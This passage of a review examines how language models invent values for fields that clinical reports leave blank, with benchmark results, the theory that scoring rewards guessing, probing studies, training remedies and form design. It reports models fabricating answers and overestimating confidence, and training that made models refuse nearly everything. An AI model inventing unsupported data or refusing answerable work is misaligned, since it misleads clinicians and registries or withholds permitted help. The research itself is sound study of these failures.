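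Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 92.6% of the questions when it read only the last visit and on 74.7% when it read the full history. All four models abstained less often with the full history. The looser scoring reduces the gap between the two versions from 16 percentage points to 9.

Giving Sonnet 4.6 only the last visit left it less text to draw on, so it invented less but also could no longer find most of the real values. On questions that asked for a laboratory result that was in the history, it was right 84% of the time with the full history and 12% of the time with only the last visit, so giving a model less text is not a solution.

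Wang and colleagues examined 307 responses to the full history that the original program had counted as answers. About a third were null answers that the program had failed to recognise. Most of the rest gave either a specific value (about 110) or only "yes" or "no" (about 86). Wang and colleagues focus on the specific values, which they describe as plausible details without support in the text, but an unsupported "no" is also a fabricated value on a form with yes/no fields.

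The conversations are artificial, and real charts have more repetition, contradictions and gaps. A hand check also found faults in 6% of the sampled questions of this type. The comparison between the last visit and the full history is more reliable than the rates, because both conditions use the same questions and models.

In an August 2026 study, Matheson and Castillo used 232 questions and the real charts of 25 patients from a registry of heart catheterisations, procedures in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the harder questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the easier ones. The prompt told them to answer when confident and to decline when not.

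The models almost never declined, answering 4,171 of 4,214 items (99%). They answered 9% of the items incorrectly. Two human abstractors, working independently, had agreed with each other on about 98% of items.

The models declined more often on harder questions, but not nearly often enough. They declined 0.2% of the simplest questions, which were about medicines and events during the procedure, and got 96% right. On questions about the timing of events, they declined 4.9% and got 62% right. The model never declined the form's questions about why the patient had come to the catheterisation laboratory and when they had arrived, but it got the reason right for 3 of the 25 patients and the arrival time right for 5.

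A question about planned bypass surgery was an exception. The model gave no answer for 6 of 24 patients, and 17 of its 18 answers were correct. If it had been as selective on the other questions, staff could have concentrated on the items it left unanswered.

This study does not provide a fabrication rate, because Matheson and Castillo did not count silent fields separately. The roughly 380 wrong answers could include values that the model misread, chose from conflicting documents, or made up. The study does show that telling these models to decline when unsure had little effect, even on questions they nearly always got wrong.

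Matheson and Castillo work for Carta Healthcare, which ran the study, and the two senior authors advise the company. Carta's abstractors also produced the reference standard. They settled the answers before anyone looked at the model's output, which reduces the risk of bias, but no independent team has repeated the work.

A model can also search a hospital database instead of reading the notes. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets researchers ask questions about a large intensive care database in plain English. The language model turns each question into a database query and reports the result. The researchers tested the tool on questions from the 2024 competition on hospital databases described earlier, including 100 that the database could not answer.

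GPT-OSS 20B, running on a laptop, correctly abstained on 69 of the 100. The other 31 were a mixture:

- In 12 cases, the model ran a valid query and gave the result the wrong name. Asked for the invoice numbers of certain patients, it returned a list of event numbers and called them invoice numbers.
- In 15 cases, it answered from general medical knowledge, for example by listing the side effects of the anaesthetic propofol.
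- In 4 cases, it asked for clarification or misunderstood the question.

Only the 12 mislabelled results closely resemble fabricated values on a form. They are hard to spot because the numbers are real and come from the right database.

The same model answered 93 of 100 answerable questions correctly, so its accuracy on those did not predict how it would handle the unanswerable ones. Al Attrach and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, which got 94 of the answerable questions right, but they did not test it on the unanswerable ones. The competition's winning system gave only 8 bad answers in the whole test, so a rate as high as 31% is avoidable on this material.

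### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the variation comes from the tests, because some silent fields are more likely than others to prompt an invented value. GPT-OSS 20B answered 16% of the unanswerable questions in RadQA and 31% of those in the M3 test. Llama 3 8B, a much older and weaker model than any of the Claude models in RadQA, fabricated values for only about 6% of the silent fields on the Turin emergency form. Comparing that rate with Claude Opus 5's 16% in RadQA doesn't show which model is more careful. Most of the 134 items on the Turin form have nothing to do with any given patient, so the note contains nothing to put in them, whereas the physicians who wrote the RadQA questions asked about things they expected the report to cover.

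A rate from one kind of field therefore can't be applied to another. If Opus 5 invented values for 16% of the Turin form fields that a note doesn't mention, it would invent about 21 values per note, which seems unlikely.

The ClinTraceBench results show that the amount of text also matters, although length may not be the cause. A full history also contains more test results than a single visit, and a model could mistake one of them for the missing result. In the study of 199 dictations, the number of errors correlated more strongly with the number of items in the answer key (0.45) than with the length of the transcript (0.24). A short, dense report could therefore be riskier than a long, rambling one.

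Changing the prompt can have a large effect even when the task stays the same. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, wrote three prompts for filling in the same 17 fields from hospital discharge summaries: one in ordinary prose, one that told the model to quote its evidence first, and one written as a questionnaire. Each field could be answered "yes", "no" or "not documented".

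Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, read the same 1,500 summaries with each prompt. Murin measured agreement between the answers on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Typical agreement between two prompts was just under 0.7 for both models, so the larger model was no more consistent overall.

When Murin merged "no" and "not documented" into one answer, most of the disagreement between prompts disappeared. The wording of the prompt had mainly changed which of those two answers a model gave when the summary was silent, and had rarely changed whether it found something in the summary. For cognitive impairment, for example, the questionnaire sometimes produced "no" where the other two prompts produced "not documented". Murin had no human answers to compare with, so the study can't show which prompt was right, but at least one must have been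 wrong each time they disagreed. Two hospitals could therefore use the same model and form but have different fabrication rates because they worded the prompt differently.

Fabrication rates also differ between models, and a larger or more expensive model doesn't always fabricate less. In ClinTraceBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated answers to 9% of the questions when given the full history, while the larger and more expensive Sonnet 4.6 fabricated answers to 25%. Jain and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 nano was more likely to miss values than to make them up. With a simple prompt, it recovered only 62% of the oestrogen receptor results in breast cancer reports.

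Finally, researchers count different things. The M3 figure is 31% if every failure to abstain counts, and 12% if only misreported data does.

Newer versions have replaced many of the models in these studies. The Japanese results, from a version of Llama 2, are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also have successors. The main model in the cardiovascular study was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its successor, Sonnet 5, came out in June 2026, two months before the study appeared.

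None of these studies measured a fabrication rate for the leading models of December 2026. Even the newest model in RadQA, Opus 5, has a successor, Opus 5.5. In Vera Zúñiga's experiment with emergency risk scores, Opus 5.5 rarely answered too early, but it could ask for the missing information, which a model filling in a registry normally can't do. The newest models in RadQA invented answers at least as often as some older ones, so a hospital that upgrades to a newer model has no reason to assume that its fabrication rate will fall.

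## Why do models fill in silent fields, and can training change that?

Several causes can lead a model to invent a value, and more than one can affect the same field. A field called "tumour size" implies that there is a size to enter. The training data contains many tumour sizes, and the report may contain some other measurement that looks like one. Most tests that developers use to compare models also give no credit for leaving an answer out. The evidence is strongest for this last cause, because when researchers changed how training scores a null answer, the model's behaviour changed too.

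### Questions that imply an answer

A registry form has a field for tumour size but usually none for whether the report gives the size. A model that takes the size field literally therefore begins as if the report contains the answer.

Training may strengthen that assumption. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that the training that makes models helpful also makes them sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with users rather than contradict them. A null answer mildly contradicts the form. But the link to form filling is a guess, since the paper discusses researchers who ask a model to criticise their ideas.

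Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *AbstentionBench*. They collected 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer, and tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on them. Some questions rested on a false statement, and the models often gave a definite answer to these instead of pointing out the mistake.

A result in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. The paper tested questions that name the possible answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", because earlier work had found that these lead models to guess. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got about 40% of them wrong, compared with about 44% of the full set of questions. So the wording did not obviously increase errors, although a model choosing between two answers will often be right by luck.

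### Typical values and nearby mentions

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In medical writing, the words "the tumour measures" nearly always come before a number. A number is therefore the most likely continuation even when the model has nothing to base it on, and the most likely numbers are typical tumour sizes.

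*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of software that extracts data from research papers, describes models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on reports of randomised trials. When given papers that were not about trials, these models invented the details that a trial report would contain. Models without this extra training also made up numbers of participants.

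A model can fill a silent field with a typical value learned from its training data, or with a real value from the wrong place in the report. The plausible wrong answers in SQuAD 2.0 were similar to the second case, because they appeared in the passage but didn't answer the question. Copying from the wrong place may also explain why models in ClinTraceBench fabricated values more often when they read the full history.

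In an older experiment by Buchmann and colleagues, GPT-4 was better at recognising unanswerable questions about scientific papers when it read the whole paper (F1 of 71) than when a search tool supplied only the two passages that best matched the question (56). Passages that resemble the question are the most likely to contain a tempting wrong answer. However, the search may sometimes have missed the real answer, in which case a null answer was reasonable but still lost marks. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction (57 with the whole article and 61 with search).

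### Tests that reward a guess

The most influential explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their argument covers both pretraining and what developers do afterwards.

For the first part, take all the plausible statements on a subject and divide them into valid ones (the true statements and "I don't know") and errors. Any language model gives each statement a probability, so it can double as a classifier. It classes a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The test for this classifier is an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

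error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the statements to which it gives a total probability of 30% also make up 30% of real text.

A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small as well. No pattern in the data separates right dates from wrong ones, so the classifier can do little better than chance on birthdays that were not in the training text. If the model gives a date for one of these, it must therefore be wrong most of the time. In a simplified version of the problem, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should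 get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

This applies only to models fresh from pretraining. A developer could easily build a system that never invents anything by having it answer a fixed list of questions and respond "I don't know" to everything else. The second part of the argument is about why later training does not bring models closer to such a system.

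Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer, while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up selecting models that guess.

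Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the theory. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

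The paper's co-author Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, that a model may be unable to retrieve a fact and that it gains by answering instead of declining, but do not separate them by experiment. It presents its own experiments as a complement to the theory, not a correction. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), the case for guessing is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even a random choice sometimes scores. With open answers, a guess helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

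The theorem about birthdays concerns facts that a model has to remember. But when a report gives no tumour size, the model can tell from the prompt that the right output is "not stated", and tests such as RadQA give full credit for that answer. So if scoring is to blame for fabricated values, a habit of guessing that models learn on other tasks must carry over to reading reports.

Telling a model how it will be scored is also not enough. In the 2026 paper, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions and told them how much credit they would get for declining to answer. When declining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, all four models still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by declining every question. The models declined more often as the credit for declining rose, but they overestimated their chances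 of being right.

Wei and colleagues tested the theory by training Llama 3.1 8B on the same factual questions under two scoring rules. Before this training, the model declined to answer 8% of test questions. That fell to 0.1% when "I don't know" was scored as an error, and rose to 37% when it was scored as neutral. Scoring during training can therefore cause guessing, at least in a small model.

Kirichenko and colleagues found signs that when training teaches a model to answer rather than decline, the habit spreads to other kinds of questions. They tested Tülu 3, an openly documented model, at successive stages of its training. The last stage rewarded the model for solving mathematics problems correctly and following precise instructions. During that stage it became worse at declining questions, including kinds it was not being trained on.

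### Do models register that the answer is missing?

A model may contain information that its output does not reflect. Slobodkin and colleagues reported in 2023 that the internal states of over-confident models could reveal that a question had no answer in the text. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers as it reads a question.

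In 2025, Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, but internal features that respond to familiar names suppressed that refusal. This could lead it to make something up when a person's name was familiar but it had learned little about them. The mechanism concerns facts remembered from training, so it may not explain why models fill in values missing from a report in the prompt.

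Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of question in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three collections, including SQuAD 2.0. Before a model produces its first word, it scores every possible word or word fragment. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin a refusal, such as "Unanswerable". A positive difference, or margin, indicates that the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

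In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore distinguished between the two kinds of question. But the margin was still positive when it should have been negative for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

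To find out where the margin came from, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each of the model's components. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. One run also pushed every dial towards fully open, and a separate run pushed every dial towards fully closed. Most dials ended up where they were pushed. The few that didn't belonged to components that mattered for the choice between answering and declining, typically about 5% of the total. Components that pushed the model towards answering tended to be in its earlier layers, while those that pushed it towards declining came later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

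Even multiplying the later components' output by 1,000 hardly changed the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered. A small separate classifier that read the same components and decided whether to answer did help. It was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margin and wrongly declined 2.5 times less often.

So the model invents at least some answers even though it contains usable information that the answer is missing. This does not establish that the model "knows" the answer is missing. A probe may be responding to the wording of the questions, for example if unanswerable questions are more often about the future. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) guards against this by comparing its probes with a classifier that uses only word frequencies, and by testing each probe on subjects it was not trained on.

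The signal can also be weak where a form-filling system would need it most. The lowest result in Nguyen and colleagues' study was 64%, for a small Llama model on SQuAD 2.0, whose passages contain plausible wrong answers, as clinical reports do. A hospital can read these signals only if it runs an open model itself, because companies that sell online access to a model don't normally expose its internal states.

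### Training on questions without answers

The obvious remedy is to train models on questions whose correct output is "no answer". After SQuAD 2.0 appeared, developers did this by adding a "no answer" output to their systems. Some also added a second program to check whether the text supported the proposed answer, as *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) recounts.

Fine-tuning on enough examples can make a small model better than a large one at recognising unanswerable questions. Buchmann and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a small Google model, on two collections that included such questions. On the one with about 232,000 training examples, Flan-T5-XL's best F1 for recognising them was 75, compared with 61 for GPT-4, which had only three examples in its prompt. On the other, with about 2,700 training examples, Flan-T5-XL reached 58 and GPT-4 reached 71. The collections also differ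 in other ways, so the amount of training data may not fully explain these results.

General-purpose training can have the opposite effect if it leaves such questions out. After the first stage of Tülu 3's later training, in which it learned from example answers, the model was better at declining most kinds of unanswerable question. But it was much worse at declining when the supplied text lacked a necessary detail, which is the closest match to a silent field. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples contained too few questions of this type.

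For questions that a model has to answer from memory, developers first have to find out what it doesn't know. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, in which they sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was correct, they changed the target answer to "I don't know" and then trained the model. This cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 53% to 34% when it had to rely on memory, but also cut its correct answers from 32% to 20%.

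R-Tuning also showed that such training can carry over badly to a different task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model got 83% right and almost never declined to answer. After R-Tuning, it declined 91% of the problems and got 2.4% right. A registry that used a model like this would contain few fabricated values but also hardly any data.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

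Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the scoring model that learns from their choices inherits this bias. This training can also encourage honesty if whoever collects the preferences rewards refusals when the model doesn't know the answer.

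Wei and colleagues compared both kinds of preference training with their own method, TruthRL. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer scores +1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1.

The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose a group has two answers, "I don't know" and a wrong one. If both score −1, neither is better than average and the model learns nothing. With TruthRL's scores, "I don't know" is above average, so the model becomes more likely to give it. If the group also contains enough correct answers, "I don't know" falls below average and becomes less likely. These scores therefore encourage the model to decline questions it gets wrong and answer those it can get right.

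The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The model also received search results that might contain the answer.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Example answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Example answers, with "I don't know" for unknown facts (R-Tuning) | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Human preferences | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
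| Preferences that reward declining unknown questions | 37.0% | 35.4% | 27.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, declining scored as an error | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, declining scored as neutral (TruthRL) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL produced 28.9 percentage points fewer wrong answers than reinforcement learning that scored declining as an error, but also 7.8 points fewer correct ones, so it removed nearly four wrong answers for each correct answer it lost. That trade-off is good for a registry in which an invented value does more harm than a blank, but it would be poor for a task such as finding new cancer cases if a missed case is more than about four times as harmful as a false alarm.

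The score for declining controls this balance. On the collection that Wei and colleagues used for training, raising the score from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but it reduced correct answers by more, from 56.6% to 50.5%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which moderate rewards for declining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

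### When models learn to decline everything

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that rewarding refusals can go badly wrong. They gave the model 1 for a success, 0 for an error and a value *c* between 0 and 1 for a safe fallback, such as declining to answer. In theory, *c* works like the penalties in the hospital database competition, because the model should answer only when its chance of success is above *c*.

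In practice, standard algorithms often taught the model to decline everything. In a maze game with a safe square near the start, the program learned to go straight to that square every time when *c* was 0.3 or more, but almost stopped using it when *c* was 0.1. A small language model trained on mathematics problems with *c* at 0.4 learned to decline all of them.

This happens because these algorithms adjust a model by comparing the outcomes of different attempts. Once nearly every attempt ends in "I don't know", there are few successes to compare against, and the adjustments shrink almost to nothing. The model then keeps saying "I don't know", even though it would score higher by answering the easy questions.

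Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, avoids this by changing what the training maximises. If *p*<sub>S</sub> is the probability of success and *p*<sub>E</sub> the probability of an error, the usual target is the expected score, *p*<sub>S</sub> + *c*(1 − *p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>E</sub>). GracefulRL instead maximises

(1 − *c*) log *p*<sub>S</sub> + *c* log(1 − *p*<sub>E</sub>).

The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, so a model that never succeeds gets a very bad score and a strong push to try again. The second term has the same effect on a model that is always wrong.

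Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters at five levels of caution, each with its own sentence in the prompt. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the model gave wrong answers to 79.1% at the boldest setting and 8.9% at the most cautious. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower at the most cautious setting. It must have declined at least 73% of the problems at that setting, nearly all of which it got wrong at the boldest.

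Although the model was trained only on mathematics, some of this caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, which includes medical and history questions, its F1 score for declining to answer rose from 0.47 at a low level of caution to 0.68 at the highest. A standard model of the same size and family scored 0.59.

### Does learning to reason make it worse?

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, a skill that developers build mainly by rewarding correct solutions in mathematics and programming. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from, and found that the reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average.

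This happened even in mathematics, where researchers removed the necessary facts from some ordinary test problems and left only the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its ability to decline unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse. The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite answer.

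These results call for some caution because another language model labelled which responses counted as declining, and its labels matched those of human judges only 88% of the time. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 also gave mixed results.

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a large medical study, seems to contradict this. It reports that asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations on a medical benchmark. Newer models of the time, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, made moderate but consistent gains.

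The two findings can both be true. Kim and colleagues changed the prompt, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues compared models with different training. Kim and colleagues also count any misleading medical content as a hallucination, including wrong answers to questions that have a right one. Reasoning can reduce those errors by helping a model find the answer. For example, Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" ten times out of ten, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. When a report omits the value, the model has no answer to find, and more reasoning gives it more opportunity to invent one.

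Tests on newer models support Kirichenko and colleagues. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. Half of the unanswerable questions were school mathematics problems with one necessary number missing. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to decline if it was. Even so, every reasoning model was worse at declining than at answering. Taken together, the ordinary versions were better at declining.

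The reasoning models usually identified the missing information, taking at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to do so, but then carried on anyway. In a parallel experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and were better than the models at recognising the unanswerable ones.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small reasoning models with a reward that penalised any reasoning after the model had established whether something was missing. The models became 14.7% better at declining on average and kept their ability to answer, and their reasoning became 44% shorter. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable.

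Reasoning itself therefore doesn't seem to be the problem. GracefulRL also trained models to reason, and its cautious model would write that it was not confident of solving a problem and then decline. The difference was whether the training gave any reward for declining. None of these experiments covers the leading models of December 2026, whose developers may already reward abstention.

### From general questions to clinical forms

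The training experiments used factual questions, mathematics and games, so their numbers don't apply directly to registries. TruthRL rewards a model for declining when it would probably be wrong, but in a registry even a correct guess for a silent field is an error. Because most breast cancers are HER2 negative, scoring entries against patients' true status would reward a model for entering "negative" whenever the report was silent, so the scoring has to depend on what the report contains.

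The mix of training examples also matters. The models that invented trial details were trained only on trial reports. If a hospital fine-tunes a model only on fields with known values, the model may always give a value, even when the report doesn't contain one.

Past registry entries are an obvious source of silent fields for training, but some fields are blank because registrars overlooked a value in the report. Training on those blanks would teach the model to omit values that the report contains, so someone has to check each blank against the report first.

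## Do better instructions, examples and form design reduce invented values?

Most hospitals cannot retrain a model, but they can change the form, the instructions, the examples in the prompt and the program that handles the output. Whether the form allows a null answer makes the biggest single difference in the published tests. The other changes are less reliable, and several reduce invented values partly by making the model miss real ones.

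### Forms with and without a null option

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models the same unanswerable question in three formats. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and a count of 870 replies, and the models were asked how people had reacted. The input included no text from the replies, so any definite answer had to be invented. The models answered in prose, in a form where every field allowed a null answer, or in a form that required a mood from a fixed list, several themes and a typical quotation.

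The table shows how often the output contained an invented answer, usually over 40 trials.

| Model | Prose | Form with a null option | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53 times) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused every time) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

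Whether GPT-5.5 invented values depended entirely on whether the form offered a null option. Most of the open models did not use the option. Haiku 4.5 did worse with it than without it, because without it the model wrote a paragraph explaining why it could not fill in the form. That response is honest, but a registry's software would treat it as a crash.

Usman also ran five of the open models with a program that limited them to words the form allowed, including the null answer. In about 200 trials, they used the null answer 12 times, always for how controversial the post was, after they had already invented the mood, the themes and the quotation.

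An instruction may not make up for a badly designed form. Telling models not to infer the mood cut inventions from 39% to 4% when they answered in prose. But the same instruction made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, when they filled in the form with no null option, though there were only ten trials per model.

The type of field matters too. In a second test, the input was a customer support ticket with no transcript of the phone call. Without a null option, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood, a fixed-list field, in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because that field was free text and it could write "no quote available". The three Claude models invented nothing in this test, so even Sonnet 4.6's earlier 90% depends heavily on the subject.

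These were not medical records, and Usman only expects that medical records would give the same result. The closest medical test, described in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), used two versions of exam questions, one with the correct option removed and one with necessary information removed. Both versions included an option that accounted for what was removed, and the prompt pointed it out. Opus 4.8 still chose a definite answer for 18 of 100 questions in one version and 20 of 100 in the other.

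A null option is therefore necessary but often not enough. The Turin pilot gave every item an "unknown" option and its own prompt, yet Llama 3 8B still filled in about 6% of the fields for which the reports gave no information.

Some prompts require an invented value. In *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, a model that can't fill a required field should enter the form's default, or the first value on the list if the form defines none. On a HER2 field with no default and the codes 0, 1, 7 and 9 in that order, this rule would record every missing result as 0, "negative", and the output would pass any format check. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even models whose output nearly always had the right structure got 17% to 31% of the values wrong.

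### Defining the null answer

A form that offers both "no" and a null answer needs instructions on when to use each. In an example from *Converting Annotated Clinical Cases into Structured Case Report Forms* (Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini, 2025), a normal temperature means "no" for fever, while creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is "not available" because the note never mentions it.

The distinction between "no" and "not documented" is easy to define, but it is hard to get a model to apply it consistently. Murin tested three prompts for one discharge-summary form. Of the smaller model's 24,523 conflicts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

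Better wording can remove many conflicts between prompts. The questionnaire prompt kept disagreeing with the other two prompts on certain fields, so Murin had the larger model rewrite it using examples of the disagreements. Two rounds of rewriting cut the targeted conflicts from 547 to 75. This made the prompts more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Examples and forced formats

Examples in a prompt show the model the required format and how often to expect a value. An example in which the report gives no value for a field should therefore make a null answer more likely. It did in Sinha and McDonald's radiology test, but omissions of values that were in the reports also increased.

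Examples made almost no difference in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues, 2026). Models had to find two kinds of pressure measurement for each of five heart vessels or groups of vessels in 1,342 Portuguese reports. The reports gave no value for 86.4% of the 13,420 fields. Adding three example reports lowered the precision of GPT-OSS 20B from 87.1% to 86.5%.

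Morgado and colleagues also tried using impossible measurements in the examples, so that a program could recognise and delete any number the model copied from an example instead of the report. Precision was 86.6%, so copying was probably not the main problem.

Constrained generation had a much larger effect. The software blocks any word that would break the form's structure, which guarantees output that a program can read. The medical model MedLlama never produced usable output without it. Morgado and colleagues combined constrained generation with a simple check that deleted any number not found in the report. The fabrication and omission rates below are calculated from their precision and recall for GPT-OSS 20B when prompted without examples.

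| Set-up | Precision | Fabrication rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free output | 87% | 2.1% | 12% |
| Free output, then number check | 87% | 2.1% | 12% |
| Forced format | 66% | 6.6% | 20% |
| Forced format, then number check | 86% | 1.9% | 26% |

Forcing the model to use the output format roughly tripled how often it invented values. The number check lowered that rate again, but with that check in place the model missed a quarter of the real measurements.

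With free output, the check did not help. About 240 extra values passed it, so they must have been numbers that occur in the report, perhaps entered for the wrong vessel. The check also deleted some correct answers because the model had fixed typing errors. Where a cardiologist had written ",93" or "089", the model returned 0.93 or 0.89, and the program could not find those numbers in the text.

A prompt can also ask the model to check its own answer before it finishes. *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) added such a step to a prompt for finding when a patient's symptoms began, and F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.94. This result covers only one field, and F1 does not show whether the gain came from fewer invented values.

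### The CL4Health 2026 task

The most useful clinical evidence comes from a competition that CL4Health (2025), a workshop on language processing for patients, launched in December 2025. Teams had to fill in all 134 items of the Turin form for emergency patients who were short of breath. CL4Health provided 10 notes with answers for training and 80 for development, and withheld the answers to another 200 for the final test. It kept the training set small because a hospital that wants to automate a form can usually supply only a few worked examples. The notes were in Italian, and professional translators produced an English version.

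*LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026) reports that the median note has values for about 12 items. But its results for the 80 development notes imply an average of about five, which fits Kaczmarek and colleagues' figures for the whole collection much better.

Team Aurum had the best English macro-F1 of the 32 entries, at 0.68. Its paper in the CL4Health (2026) programme describes separate extraction modules built on Qwen3-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba. A final score can't show which part of a system helped, so the experiments that two other teams ran on their own designs are more informative.

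### Asking first whether the information is there

Sommer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, used MedGemma-27B, which a hospital can run on its own computers. Their program handles each item separately:

1. It sends the model the note and the name of the item, and asks whether the note contains information about it. The model may answer only "y" or "n". The instructions forbid assumptions beyond the text and warn about negations and unclear mentions.
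2. If the answer is "n", the program records "unknown" and goes on to the next item.
3. If the answer is "y", the program sends a second prompt asking for the value. For most items the model must choose from the allowed list. For measurements it must copy the number and unit from the note.

The second prompt still includes "unknown" as an option, so the model can revise its first answer. In Sommer and colleagues' example, the item is chronic lung disease, and the note describes an elderly patient with seizures but doesn't mention lung disease. The example continues as if the model had answered "y" to the first prompt. That answer would be a mistake, and choosing "unknown" at the second prompt would be the last chance to correct it.

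Both prompts include ten examples for the item, one from each training note. Since most items are missing from most notes, most of these examples must have a null answer.

Sommer and colleagues tested the two steps and the examples separately. The last two columns are worked out from the paper's figures.

| Set-up | Macro-F1 | False values per correct value | Share of findable values missed |
|---|---|---|---|
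| Neither | 0.330 | 12.6 | 4% |
| Two steps | 0.423 | 2.5 | 23% |
| Examples | 0.572 | 1.3 | 19% |
| Both | 0.604 | 1.1 | 27% |

The paper's "TPR, FPR and FNR" add up to 100%, so they can't be the usual rates. The table above treats them as shares of all entries except correct null answers. "Findable" values are those the model either got right or missed.

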